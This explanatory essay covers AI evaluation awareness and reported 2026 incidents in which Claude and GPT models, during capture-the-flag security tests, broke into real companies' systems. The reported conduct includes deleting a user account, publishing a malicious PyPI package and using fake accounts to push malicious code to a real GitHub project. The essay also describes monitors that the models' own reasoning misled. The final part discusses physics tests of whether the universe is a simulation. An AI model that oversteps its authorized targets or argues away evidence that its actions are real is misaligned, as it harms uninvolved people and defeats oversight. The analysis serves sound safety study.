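Reports on models released in 2026 suggest that the problem persists. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than its earlier models did. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organization Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. In its safety report for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tells readers to consider the alignment results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

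OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. A blog post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, discusses what is probably the same test, although it says that Sol overstepped in a majority of cases. It reports that at least half the time, Astra's reasoning mentioned how it would be graded, and argues that the test was easy to recognize.

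If Astra had behaved well in half the runs only because it recognized the test, and had overstepped as often as Sol in the other half, it would have overstepped in about 24 per cent of all runs. The observed rate was zero, so the awareness that Astra put into words cannot explain the whole improvement. The published figures do not rule out that unspoken awareness in the remaining runs explains the rest.

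### Whether the actions are real

These measurements all concern whether a model can recognize a test, which is a separate question from whether its actions have real effects. People run a test to learn about the model, and the commands the model sends may stay inside the test or reach a live system. In 2026, some Claude models acted on real companies' systems during tests. Conversely, a customer may have a model practise on a copy of a database, so that real use changes nothing outside the copy.

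OpenAI's simulated tools can look things up on live services but not change anything there, much like the simulator that forwards real meter readings. If someone mistakenly gave the tools permission to make changes, actions taken in the session would be real even though it was still a test.

Evaluation and deployment are sometimes hard to distinguish. Most of the real conversations that OpenAI's classifier wrongly labeled as tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. Someone who asks a model a trick question to see what it can do is testing it in the ordinary sense, but may still act on the answer.

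EvalDetectBench labels its transcripts by where they came from, not by whether anything in them had an effect. One of its questions comes close to covering effects, since it is about whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone in a concrete, real-world way. On two of the benchmarks, when asked about origin, GPT-5.4 classified 90 and 100 per cent of the transcripts as tests. When asked about harm, it gave the answer that points to a test for only 35 per cent of them. Li and colleagues combine such answers into a single score for evaluation awareness, which hides the disagreement.

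A model that treats "this is a test" as if it meant "nothing I do here is real" can be badly wrong. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that it is in a test, that one test in twenty has a connection to a live system, and that real use always does. The probability that its actions are real is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

or about one in seven. Even if the model became certain that it was in a test, the probability would fall only to 5 per cent.

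## Claude models that took real systems for simulated ones

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that, after OpenAI reported a similar break-in by its own models, staff searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. They found six runs that led to an intrusion, four of them against the same organization.

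Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a made-up scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that the environment was a simulation and that the model had no internet access. The machines were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the exercises. Neither company noticed at the time. The instructions also did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

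The models were right that they were in a test. Two of the three were wrong about where their actions ended.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment based largely on replays. Researchers took the record of a run up to some point, sometimes altered it, and had the model continue from there many times. They also stopped partway through the record to ask the model questions.

### A real company with the fictional company's name

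Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with nearly the same name.

In all four runs, the model broke into that business's systems, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the closely studied run, it also deleted a user's account. In every run, it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but did not stop. In two of the runs, it argued that the business must be part of the exercise.

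When researchers paused the record and asked Opus 4.7 about its situation, it said 89 per cent of the time that the business was real, and 75 per cent of the time that the model had permission to access the system. When they followed up by asking who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not have permission.

Opus 4.7 therefore knew that its actions were real but was mistaken about whether it was allowed to take them. In unaltered replays, it acted against the business about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record of a long-established company left the rate almost unchanged at 67 per cent. A notice on the system forbidding access cut it to 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reading. An instruction forbidding access cut it to zero.

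### A package on the public registry

Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its exercise suggesting that the fictional company's computers would install a software package that did not yet exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Opening an account took hundreds of actions. It tried many email services, looked for a phone number, and tried to find money to pay for one.

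The package stayed online for less than an hour before PyPI removed it. It ran on fifteen real systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's database.

Shortly after choosing this plan, Mythos 5 had noted that the registry's protection against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet, and that if it was real, publishing there would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognize the certificate authorities (the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites) and the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. It never seriously reconsidered. When the security companies' scanners began installing the package, it took them for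 scripted actors in the exercise.

### A model that tested the internet and then stopped

The third model is one that Anthropic uses internally for research. The exercise automatically shut down its target machine after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while searching for it. Unlike Mythos 5, the model then ran a series of tests.

The model found that a certificate authority's digital fingerprint exactly matched the one it knew to be genuine. But a well-known public store of files was missing, and one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model judged too fast for the route the message had to take. It decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. Both signs have ordinary explanations, since owners remove files and a machine along the route can answer from a stored copy.

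The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, mistook the machines near its old target for other contestants' machines, and broke into one company's systems. It later saw that the company was real and had no connection to the exercise, and it stopped.

In July Anthropic pointed to this as a hopeful sign, but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The replays weakened it further. When replayed from the moment it had recognized the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the decisions are closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is true. The evidence did have some effect, because the model never stopped in replays where researchers replaced the company's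 name with a fictitious one.

### Unfamiliar certificates and the year 2026

For both of its reasons, Mythos 5 compared an observation with what it remembered from training. A plant operator also compares a gauge with remembered gauges, but the operator's memories are as recent as last week, while a model's knowledge of the world ends with its training data.

Developers take months to finish and release a model, and customers then use it for months or years, so a model in real use nearly always sees a later date than it expects. A simulation that takes its date from the host computer shows the same late date, which is therefore about as likely in the simulation as in real use. Mythos 5 apparently misjudged what a real system would show, as if the real world had stayed in the year the model's training data ended. Anthropic found the same mistake in later tests, where a Claude model argued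 that it was really 2025 and that genuine certificates would therefore have 2025 dates.

The certificates are slightly better evidence, because they carry digital signatures. Someone who builds an imitation internet doesn't have the real authorities' private keys and has to create their own authority, which a model may not recognize. But real authorities also start using new certificates, and many companies insert their own to inspect their staff's traffic.

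An authority's name proves little about whether the authority is genuine. The authorities that Mythos 5 failed to recognize were genuine, and an imitator can copy a genuine authority's name, though not its signature. The internal research model's fingerprint test was a step towards checking the signature, because the fingerprint identifies the right public key.

The two reasons may also have had the same cause. If the authorities had changed since the model's training, the certificates and the date were both evidence only that time had passed, and the model counted the same fact twice by treating them as separate evidence.

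Suppose a model begins 95 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, or odds of 19 to 1. Each row below starts from this figure, and the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Observation | Probability if real | Probability if simulated | Probability of a simulation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock shows a later year than the model expects | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Unfamiliar certificate authorities | 10% | 30% | 98% |
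| Dozens of unrelated public services, all working | 80% | 4% | 49% |

The working services are 20 times likelier if the internet is real, so they change the odds of a simulation from 19 to 1 to 19 to 20, a probability of about 49 per cent. Counting the certificates as well makes the odds 57 to 20, or 74 per cent, which leaves about one chance in four that the package would reach strangers' computers. Without the certificates, a second, independent observation as strong as the working services would lower the probability of a simulation from 49 per cent to less than 5.

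In one exchange during the replays, a researcher asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5 per cent, citing the certificates and the clock. The researcher asked why it was going ahead if there was a 5 per cent chance of doing harm, and it lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent, or less. It had received no new evidence between the two answers. By Bayes' rule, even a fall from 5 to 2 per cent requires evidence that is 2.6 times as likely if the target is simulated as if it is real.

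### How a false instruction raises the prior

The false instruction can account for a prior as high as 95 per cent. Suppose that in 95 per cent of simulated networks and, by mistake, in 5 per cent of live ones, testers tell the model that there is no internet access. A model that at first thought the two kinds of network equally likely should then put the odds of a simulation at 19 to 1, or 95 per cent. A Claude model may lean towards a simulation even without the instruction. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models tend to conclude they are in one whenever they are uncertain.

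No one knows how often such statements are false. The news site BTW Media argues that six runs in 141,006 is not a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, exercise and configuration. The count was also incomplete. In August Anthropic found more runs with internet access, and among them a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so, and it broke into a third party's system. In its reasoning, the model never called the environment simulated, but it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

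A high prior for a simulation should not have survived the discovery of a working internet, because most of that prior belonged to simulations without one. Take 1,000 exercises with this instruction, and suppose, again only for illustration, that they divide as follows:

- 940 have no internet of any kind
- 10 have an imitation of the whole internet
- 50 have a live connection by mistake

If 50 of 1,000 exercises use the real internet, 10 imitate it and 940 do neither, a model that finds what looks like the whole internet can rule out the 940. Of the 60 left, 50 are live, so the probability that the internet is real is 83 per cent. Even if only 5 were live and there were still 10 imitations, the probability would be one in three.

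Mythos 5 and the internal research model instead took their confidence that they were in an ordinary exercise and applied it to the idea that they were in a complete replica of the internet. Such a replica would by definition look like the real internet, so it can explain any observation, including those that should count against an ordinary exercise. But it would be enormously expensive, and hardly anyone would have a reason to build one for a routine test. A model that adopts this explanation has to start again from the prior probability that such a replica exists, which is tiny.

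Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction cannot turn out to be false, and it applies whether the internet is real or simulated. If it affects the model's estimate at all, it probably makes a real connection seem more likely, since few people forbid something impossible.

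### Whether the stated belief explained the actions

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1 per cent as real in its reasoning. It had described 72 per cent as simulated and had not addressed the question for the remaining 27 per cent. In the internal research model's series of tests, the shares judged real were 66 per cent out of context and 31 per cent in the run.

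Bayes' rule would produce part of this gap, because the separate copies had not read the false instruction. An agent that starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a simulation can reasonably take an ordinary-looking web page for a simulated one. But evidence should gradually outweigh a prior, and in Mythos 5's run the opposite happened. Researchers paused the record at several points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had chosen its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 per cent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package.

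During the run, the software twice replaced the record with a summary to save space. The model's acknowledgements fell to near zero after the first summary and rose to about 40 per cent after the second. Its stated belief therefore seems to have depended partly on how its notes described the situation.

Researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from just before it committed itself to the package, with and without added signs that the system was real. The signs raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time in both cases.

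An explicit statement that the machine was a live host on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route to the registry, but in 22 per cent of those replays the model then looked for a simulated way to publish the package. A reminder of which systems were part of the exercise stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity makes it more likely to carry on with the plan.

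The researchers also used tools that translate a model's activations into words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation contained a sign that the environment was real. The translations sometimes include false details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model had unexpressed doubts.

A model may also be biased in how it reads evidence because it has no acceptable way to give up. Researchers replayed the internal research model's run, adding an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Without that option, it kept looking for something to attack, and it could continue only if the machines it found were fair targets.

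### An operational failure or a failure of the model

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had false information about their environment and were doing what the exercise asked. But it added that Mythos 5 should not have gone to such lengths to publish the package, whatever it believed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* later gave a simpler account, in which the model believed what its instructions said.

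By September Anthropic no longer accepted its first interpretation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents partly to the models' biased reasoning about the evidence and their reckless willingness to keep going when others might be harmed. It still holds that the models never pursued a goal beyond their exercises, and that the incidents would not have happened on an isolated network.

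The revised reading fits the experiments better. If a false belief alone had caused Mythos 5's attack, the model should have attacked less often when evidence led it to write that the target might be real, but it did not. However, the replays began with much of the earlier plan already in the record, so they are better evidence of how hard it was to stop the model partway than of what it would have done from a fresh start with honest instructions.

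Outside critics have focused on the testers. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes, and that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. BTW Media argues that an independent system should have decided whether the model could contact each destination. Such a system needs only a list of permitted addresses, so its decision to block a message doesn't depend on knowing what is real or what the model believes.

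One of Anthropic's results supports keeping this check separate from the model's reasoning. The company gave the Mythos 5 record to one of its monitors, which is also a language model. With the reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because it accepted the argument that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and responses, it flagged about 50 per cent.

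Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Irregular was running its own investigation. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, signed an agreement to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is about AI research inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from METR's work on the incidents.

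### Tests with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another set of incidents on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what the models can do. An accidental connection therefore cannot explain these incidents.

Agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions.

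Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes the most serious run. Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrongly assumed that an outside project there belonged to its target, and tried to add malicious code to the project. When the maintainer refused, the model created fake accounts to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when it reached its time limit.

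In August AISI was uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people, according to its technical paper as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. AISI and Anthropic both published further findings on 23 October.

Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports AISI's finding that the model often justified its actions in its reasoning by treating real targets as simulated. But it also continued after repeatedly receiving information that the targets were real people with no connection to the test. When AISI asked whether going ahead would cause harm, the model often acknowledged the risk.

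According to Infobae, Mythos 5 described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation and other users in the same conversation as real people. Both groups reached the model through the same website, so a judgement based on the evidence would probably have treated them the same way. The obvious difference between them is that the plan required deceiving the maintainers.

Infobae also reports that when Anthropic replayed the episode from a point before the attack, the model started the attack 83 per cent of the time. When researchers edited its notes to warn that real people could be harmed, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model gave it up in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent with explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Kumari reports the same 83 per cent but compares it with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

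Newer models do better when such situations are recreated, but the recreations are themselves simulations. In September, Anthropic built impossible capture-the-flag tasks on an imitation internet, combining elements of its own incidents and AISI's. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had stated, correctly this time, that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

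XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. Tests on the imitation internet cannot easily settle this, because a newer model might hold back there either because it cares more about possible victims or because it has recognized the test and expects somebody to read the record. Only greater care for victims would protect a stranger on the real internet.

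## Physical tests of whether the universe is a simulation

The Claude models compared their surroundings with what they remembered of the real internet. If the whole observable universe is a simulation, its inhabitants have no memories of anything else and no one outside to contact. They can still look for flaws in the laws of physics, or for natural processes that a simulator would struggle to compute. Physicists have proposed tests of both kinds, and each starts from a guess about how the simulator works, because the traces a program leaves depend on what it stores and which calculations it simplifies.

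### A universe stored on a grid

*Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) starts from simulations that physicists already run. To calculate how the strong force holds protons and neutrons together, physicists replace space and time with a grid of points and store the fields' values at each point. These grids are a few femtometres wide, with points about 0.1 femtometres apart. A femtometre is 10^-15 metres, roughly the size of a proton.

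Doubling the width of such a grid multiplies the computation needed by about 32, and halving the spacing multiplies it by about 64. Beane and colleagues expected computing power to keep growing until people could simulate a cell or even a human being this way. They then asked what the inhabitants of such a simulation might notice, assuming that our universe is an early simulation that runs on a cubic grid and uses relatively little computation.

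Simulating space as a grid of points limits how much energy a particle can have. In quantum mechanics a particle is also a wave, and its momentum is Planck's constant divided by its wavelength. The shortest wave a row of points can represent goes up at one point and down at the next, so its wavelength is twice the spacing. Any shorter wave would have the same values at the points as some longer one. This minimum wavelength sets a maximum momentum, and therefore a maximum energy.

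A cubic grid also makes some directions different from others, because the points are closer together along the edges of the cubes than along the diagonals. For a particle without mass, Beane and colleagues give the rule

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2)

where b is the spacing, E is the energy, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the parts of the momentum along the three axes, in units that make the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal to 1. When the momentum is small, each sine nearly equals the number inside it, and the rule becomes E² = k₁² + k₂² + k₃². That is the ordinary law for such a particle, and it is the same in every direction.

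At large momentum, the rule gives different energies in different directions. A particle with the largest possible momentum along an axis, π/b, has an energy of 1.76/b. With the same momentum along a diagonal, it has an energy of 2.23/b, about 27 per cent more. At a momentum of 0.1/b the difference is only about 0.03 per cent, and below that it shrinks with the square of the momentum. Physicists therefore need the most energetic particles they can find to detect the grid.

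### The limit from cosmic rays

Those particles are cosmic rays, which reach the Earth from space. A few have energies above 10^20 electronvolts, or 10^11 GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts). This is about 16 joules, the energy of a tennis ball moving at 85 kilometres an hour, in a single particle. If the grid capped energies much below that, these particles could not exist. The cap is roughly the reduced Planck constant ħ times the speed of light c, divided by the spacing, so

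spacing ≤ ħc / energy ≈ (2 × 10^-16 GeV metres) / (10^11 GeV) = 2 × 10^-27 metres

Physicists often state the same result as an inverse spacing of at least about 10^11 GeV. A grid at this limit would have about a trillion points across the width of a proton, but its spacing would still be about a hundred million times the Planck length, the scale at which most physicists expect current theories of space and time to fail.

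The number of cosmic rays falls steeply at around this energy. A grid would cause such a drop, but ordinary physics also explains it. Space is full of faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe. A proton with enough energy can collide with this radiation, turn briefly into a heavier particle and lose energy, so few protons arrive from far away with more than about 10^20 electronvolts.

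The arrival directions of the most energetic cosmic rays could distinguish a fall caused by the grid from one caused by collisions. If the grid were responsible, the directions would have the symmetry of a cube. If the grid spacing were much smaller, collisions would remove the particles before they reached energies at which the grid mattered, and the pattern would disappear. Uneven arrivals across the sky would not be enough to establish a grid, since the sources of cosmic rays may be unevenly spread.

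Beane and colleagues also derived weaker limits from precise measurements of particles. The least computationally demanding way to simulate matter on a grid makes each particle a slightly stronger magnet than it would be in continuous space, by an amount proportional to its mass and the grid spacing. In 2012 the measured magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, differed slightly from the theoretical value. If a grid caused the whole difference, its inverse spacing would be about 3.6 × 10^7 GeV. Such a grid would also cap particle energies at about that level, but cosmic rays exceed it by a factor of nearly 3,000. Comparing two measurements of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, gave a limit of 4 × 10^8 GeV on the inverse spacing.

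### What the grid limit assumes

The limit from cosmic rays depends on several assumptions:

- The simulator uses a cubic grid with the same spacing everywhere and at all times.
- A classical computer runs the simulation by methods like those of present grid calculations.
- Protons, which consist of smaller particles, obey the same energy rule on the grid as elementary particles do.
- The simulators have found ways to put gravity and the weak nuclear force on a grid, which nobody on Earth had managed in 2012.

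The first assumption is the easiest to doubt. Beane and colleagues expect later simulators to save computation by using adaptive grids. A program that used a fine grid around each energetic particle and a coarse one elsewhere would have no fixed cap on particle energy. Better formulas would also remove most of the magnetic effect, so the limits from muons and electrons are less general than the one from cosmic rays.

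A simulator that uses a uniform grid can avoid detection by making the grid finer, but this requires much more computation. If the computation needed kept growing as it does in present calculations, a grid with its spacing at the cosmic-ray limit would need about 10^64 times as much for the same volume as one with a spacing of 0.1 femtometres. Beane and colleagues argue that because a simulator's resources are finite, there will always be some spacing that the inhabitants could in principle discover. This argument applies only to simulators that use a grid, and the spacing could be too small for any instrument the inhabitants will ever build.

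The absence of a coarse grid is weak evidence against a simulation unless most simulators would use one. If someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that we are in a simulation, and that one simulator in ten would use a grid coarse enough to show up in existing data, then finding no grid lowers that chance only to about 18 per cent.

Finding a grid would not settle the question either, because physicists have considered theories in which space consists of separate points and no computer is involved. A cubic pattern in the cosmic rays would be evidence for a simulation only to the extent that a simulated universe is more likely than an unsimulated one to produce it.

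### Details computed only when somebody looks

A simulator could save far more computation by leaving out whatever nobody is observing. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* compares this to a video game that draws only the parts of a scene the player can see. *On testing the simulation theory* (Campbell et al., 2017) proposes testing for this with a variant of a well-known experiment on light.

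When physicists send photons one at a time through two slits, the hits on a screen gradually form stripes, unless something records which slit each photon used. In a delayed-choice quantum eraser, each photon has a partner that carries this information. After the first photon has hit the screen, experimenters can measure the partner to either reveal the slit or permanently erase the information. When they sort the hits by the partners' results, each group shows stripes if they erased the information, but not if they revealed the slit.

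Campbell and colleagues want to know whether the stripes depend on a detector's having recorded the slit or on an experimenter's being able to learn what it recorded. They consider three outcomes:

- One of the experiment's expected steps fails, which they would treat as a break in how the program renders reality.
- Events take shape when the information becomes available to an experimenter, which they would take as a sign of a simulation.
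- Stripes appear even though a record of the slits exists, which they call a paradox.

This list includes no ordinary outcome that would count as evidence against a simulation. Any real test must have one, because if some results are more likely in a simulation than in a real universe, others must be less likely.

Quantum mechanics predicts that any physical record of which slit a particle went through removes the interference stripes, whether or not anybody reads the record. An experiment that confirmed this would rule out a program that waits for a person to look before computing what happened and lets the delay affect the pattern. It would not rule out a program that fills in the details when a detector fires, or one that waits for a person but then calculates what quantum mechanics predicts. A violation would be a major discovery, but physicists would first look for a mistake in the experiment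 and then for a better theory of measurement.

*Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports an objection by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder that nobody has explained what algorithm such a program could use. The program would have to identify conscious observers, anticipate what they were about to examine, and fill in the details without visible inconsistency.

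Hossenfelder adds that a program cannot generally ignore small-scale events and still get large-scale ones right. Climate models use grids tens of kilometres wide and replace everything smaller with approximations. These work as well as they do because scientists can check them against the real weather. A simulator that invented a universe from scratch would have no such check. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in OpenAI's simulated coding tools when a model departs from the recorded session.

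The objection shows that rendering on demand is harder than the video-game comparison suggests, but not that it is impossible. It also doesn't apply to a simulator that computes everything.

### Materials that are too costly to calculate

If the simulator computes everything, inhabitants can look for something in nature that would take a computer far too long to calculate. The behavior of some quantum materials seems to be this hard to calculate. Physicists often study materials with the Monte Carlo method, in which a program draws random arrangements of the particles and takes a weighted average over them. This works well if all the weights are positive. In many quantum systems, some weights are negative and nearly cancel the positive ones, a difficulty physicists call the sign problem.

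The cancellation leaves a small remainder, and the program must draw enough samples to distinguish it from random error. If the remainder halves with each added particle, the number of samples must quadruple, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. Ten particles then require about a million samples, and a hundred require about 10^60.

For many materials, physicists have found an alternative description that has no negative weights and so avoids the sign problem. In *Geometric and computational aspects of chiral topological quantum matter*, Golan (2021) proves that the main kinds of Monte Carlo method cannot use such a description for a broad class of "chiral" phases of matter, where heat tends to flow around the edge in one direction. In *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*, Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017) had earlier studied how the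 sign problem relates to the characteristic responses of such phases.

If such a material exists in a laboratory, a classical computer using these methods could hardly be simulating it particle by particle with reasonable computing resources. But the proofs cover only one family of methods, and a better classical method could exist that nobody has found. A quantum computer could follow the particles' behaviour without drawing weighted samples. A simulator that only has to satisfy the experimenters could also generate the instrument readings without simulating the particles.

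### A slow simulator

Even a simulator that took no computational shortcuts could run slowly without the inhabitants noticing. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (Wilson, Dickey and colleagues, 2022) describes a large machine that simulates a smaller one. The smaller machine's clock advances by one tick only when the larger machine has finished computing the smaller machine's next state. If the larger machine finishes one state at step 1 and the next at step 10, the inhabitants experience a single tick, just as they would if the second state had taken a billion years.

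Wilson and colleagues prove that the smaller machine cannot work out how many steps the larger one took between ticks unless the larger one provides the answer. The result follows almost directly from their model, because the answer depends on intermediate states that the smaller machine can never read. Unlike a program with a network connection, the inhabitants of a simulated universe have no outside clock to check.

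A quantum computer that solves a problem quickly is not evidence against a classical simulator. The simulator may need an enormous number of steps to compute the answer, but the inhabitants' clocks do not advance during those steps.

Approximations can also stay hidden if they are smaller than the inhabitants' uncertainty about what they measured. Someone who knows the length of a pendulum only to within 1 per cent can predict its period only to within about half a per cent, so they can't detect a smaller error in the simulated period. Such errors stay hidden only if the inhabitants can't reduce their uncertainty with better instruments or more measurements. Wilson and colleagues conjecture that nobody can prove from inside that the universe is a simulation.

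The people running the simulation would notice how slow it was, though its inhabitants would find no trace of this. A machine that drew a billion billion samples a second would need about 5 × 10^34 years to draw the 10^60 samples in the example of a hundred particles. It is hard to imagine anyone waiting that long, so the amount of computation required can be a reason to think such simulations are rare.

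### How much energy a simulated Earth would need

Slowness does not reduce the amount of information a simulator has to store. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimates how much energy the storage would take. A computer that erases one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. For the number of bits, Vazza uses the Bekenstein bound, which is the most information that a sphere of radius R and energy E can contain:

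bits ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

For the Earth, using the energy equivalent of its whole mass, this gives about 10^75 bits. Vazza assumes a computer at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, and considers three cases.

| What the simulator reproduces | Information in bits | Minimum energy in joules |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe, down to the Planck length | 3.5 × 10^124 | 9 × 10^101 |
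| The Earth, down to the Planck length | 9.8 × 10^74 | 3 × 10^52 |
| The Earth, in the least detail that fits experiments | 1.7 × 10^51 | 4 × 10^28 |

The first figure is about 3 × 10^30 times all the energy in the visible universe. The second is about half the energy that would come from converting a small globular cluster of hundreds of thousands of stars entirely into energy, and the simulator would need about that much again for every time step. A computer that never erased information could in principle avoid using this energy, but Vazza points out that correcting errors requires erasing.

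The figures for full detail are much higher than a simulator would need. The Bekenstein bound, about 10^75 bits, is the most information that an object of the Earth's size and energy could hold, and the actual Earth may require far less. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, so the bound works out to about 10^25 bits per atom, far more detail than any experiment examines.

Vazza's third case allows for this. Earthquake waves reveal structures in Earth's deep interior only if they are larger than about 100 kilometres, so a simulator that had to reproduce only those waves might be able to treat most of the planet very roughly. But neutrinos from space also pass through the whole Earth, and detectors have recorded one with an energy of about 10^17 electronvolts. Vazza takes its wavelength, about 10^-23 metres, as the coarsest resolution that a simulated Earth could have.

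Storing this coarser Earth would take as much energy as the Sun radiates in about two minutes, which Vazza accepts an advanced civilization might supply. He still concludes that the simulation is impossible, because running it fast enough would take an unattainable amount of computing power. This conclusion depends on how long the simulators are willing to wait, since the people inside would not notice that the simulation was slow. It also depends on simulating the whole planet at the resolution that a neutrino requires. Very few neutrinos leave a signal in a detector, so a program could calculate the paths of those few in detail and approximate the surrounding rock.

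Vazza limits his conclusion to simulators in a universe with physical laws like ours. The blog post *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, which announces a published reply, accepts that such a universe cannot simulate a similar one, but argues that this misses the basic premise of Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. The limitation matters because inhabitants of a simulation would learn their physics from inside it. The energy limits they measured would be part of the program, and the simulators' world may have different ones.

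### Unprovable statements

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim to rule out every simulation at once, on grounds of logic instead of cost. Their argument has five steps:

1. A computable theory of all physics would consist of a finite list of axioms and rules for deriving consequences from them. It would be consistent and rich enough to express arithmetic.
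2. By Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every system of this kind leaves some true statements that it cannot prove.
3. Some of these unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. A complete account of nature therefore needs something beyond algorithms, which Faizal and colleagues call non-algorithmic understanding.
5. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave part of nature out.

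They conclude that the universe is "definitely not a simulation".

In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that a computer can carry out a process without proving everything about it. The paper is a short preprint from December that he describes as a personal project. His example is Conway's Game of Life, which uses a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells are dead in the next round. No algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. But anyone can work out the next round of any pattern by hand, and then the one after that.

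Gödel's theorem would prevent a simulation only if some physical process had to solve an undecidable problem for the universe to move from one moment to the next. Redden notes that there is no evidence of such a process. Faizal and colleagues cite real results about undecidable problems in physics, such as the result that no algorithm can decide for every quantum material whether there is a gap between its lowest possible energy and the next one. But this result concerns idealized samples of unlimited size. For any finite sample, a computer can calculate the energies as precisely as an experiment could measure them, although the calculation may take an extremely long time.

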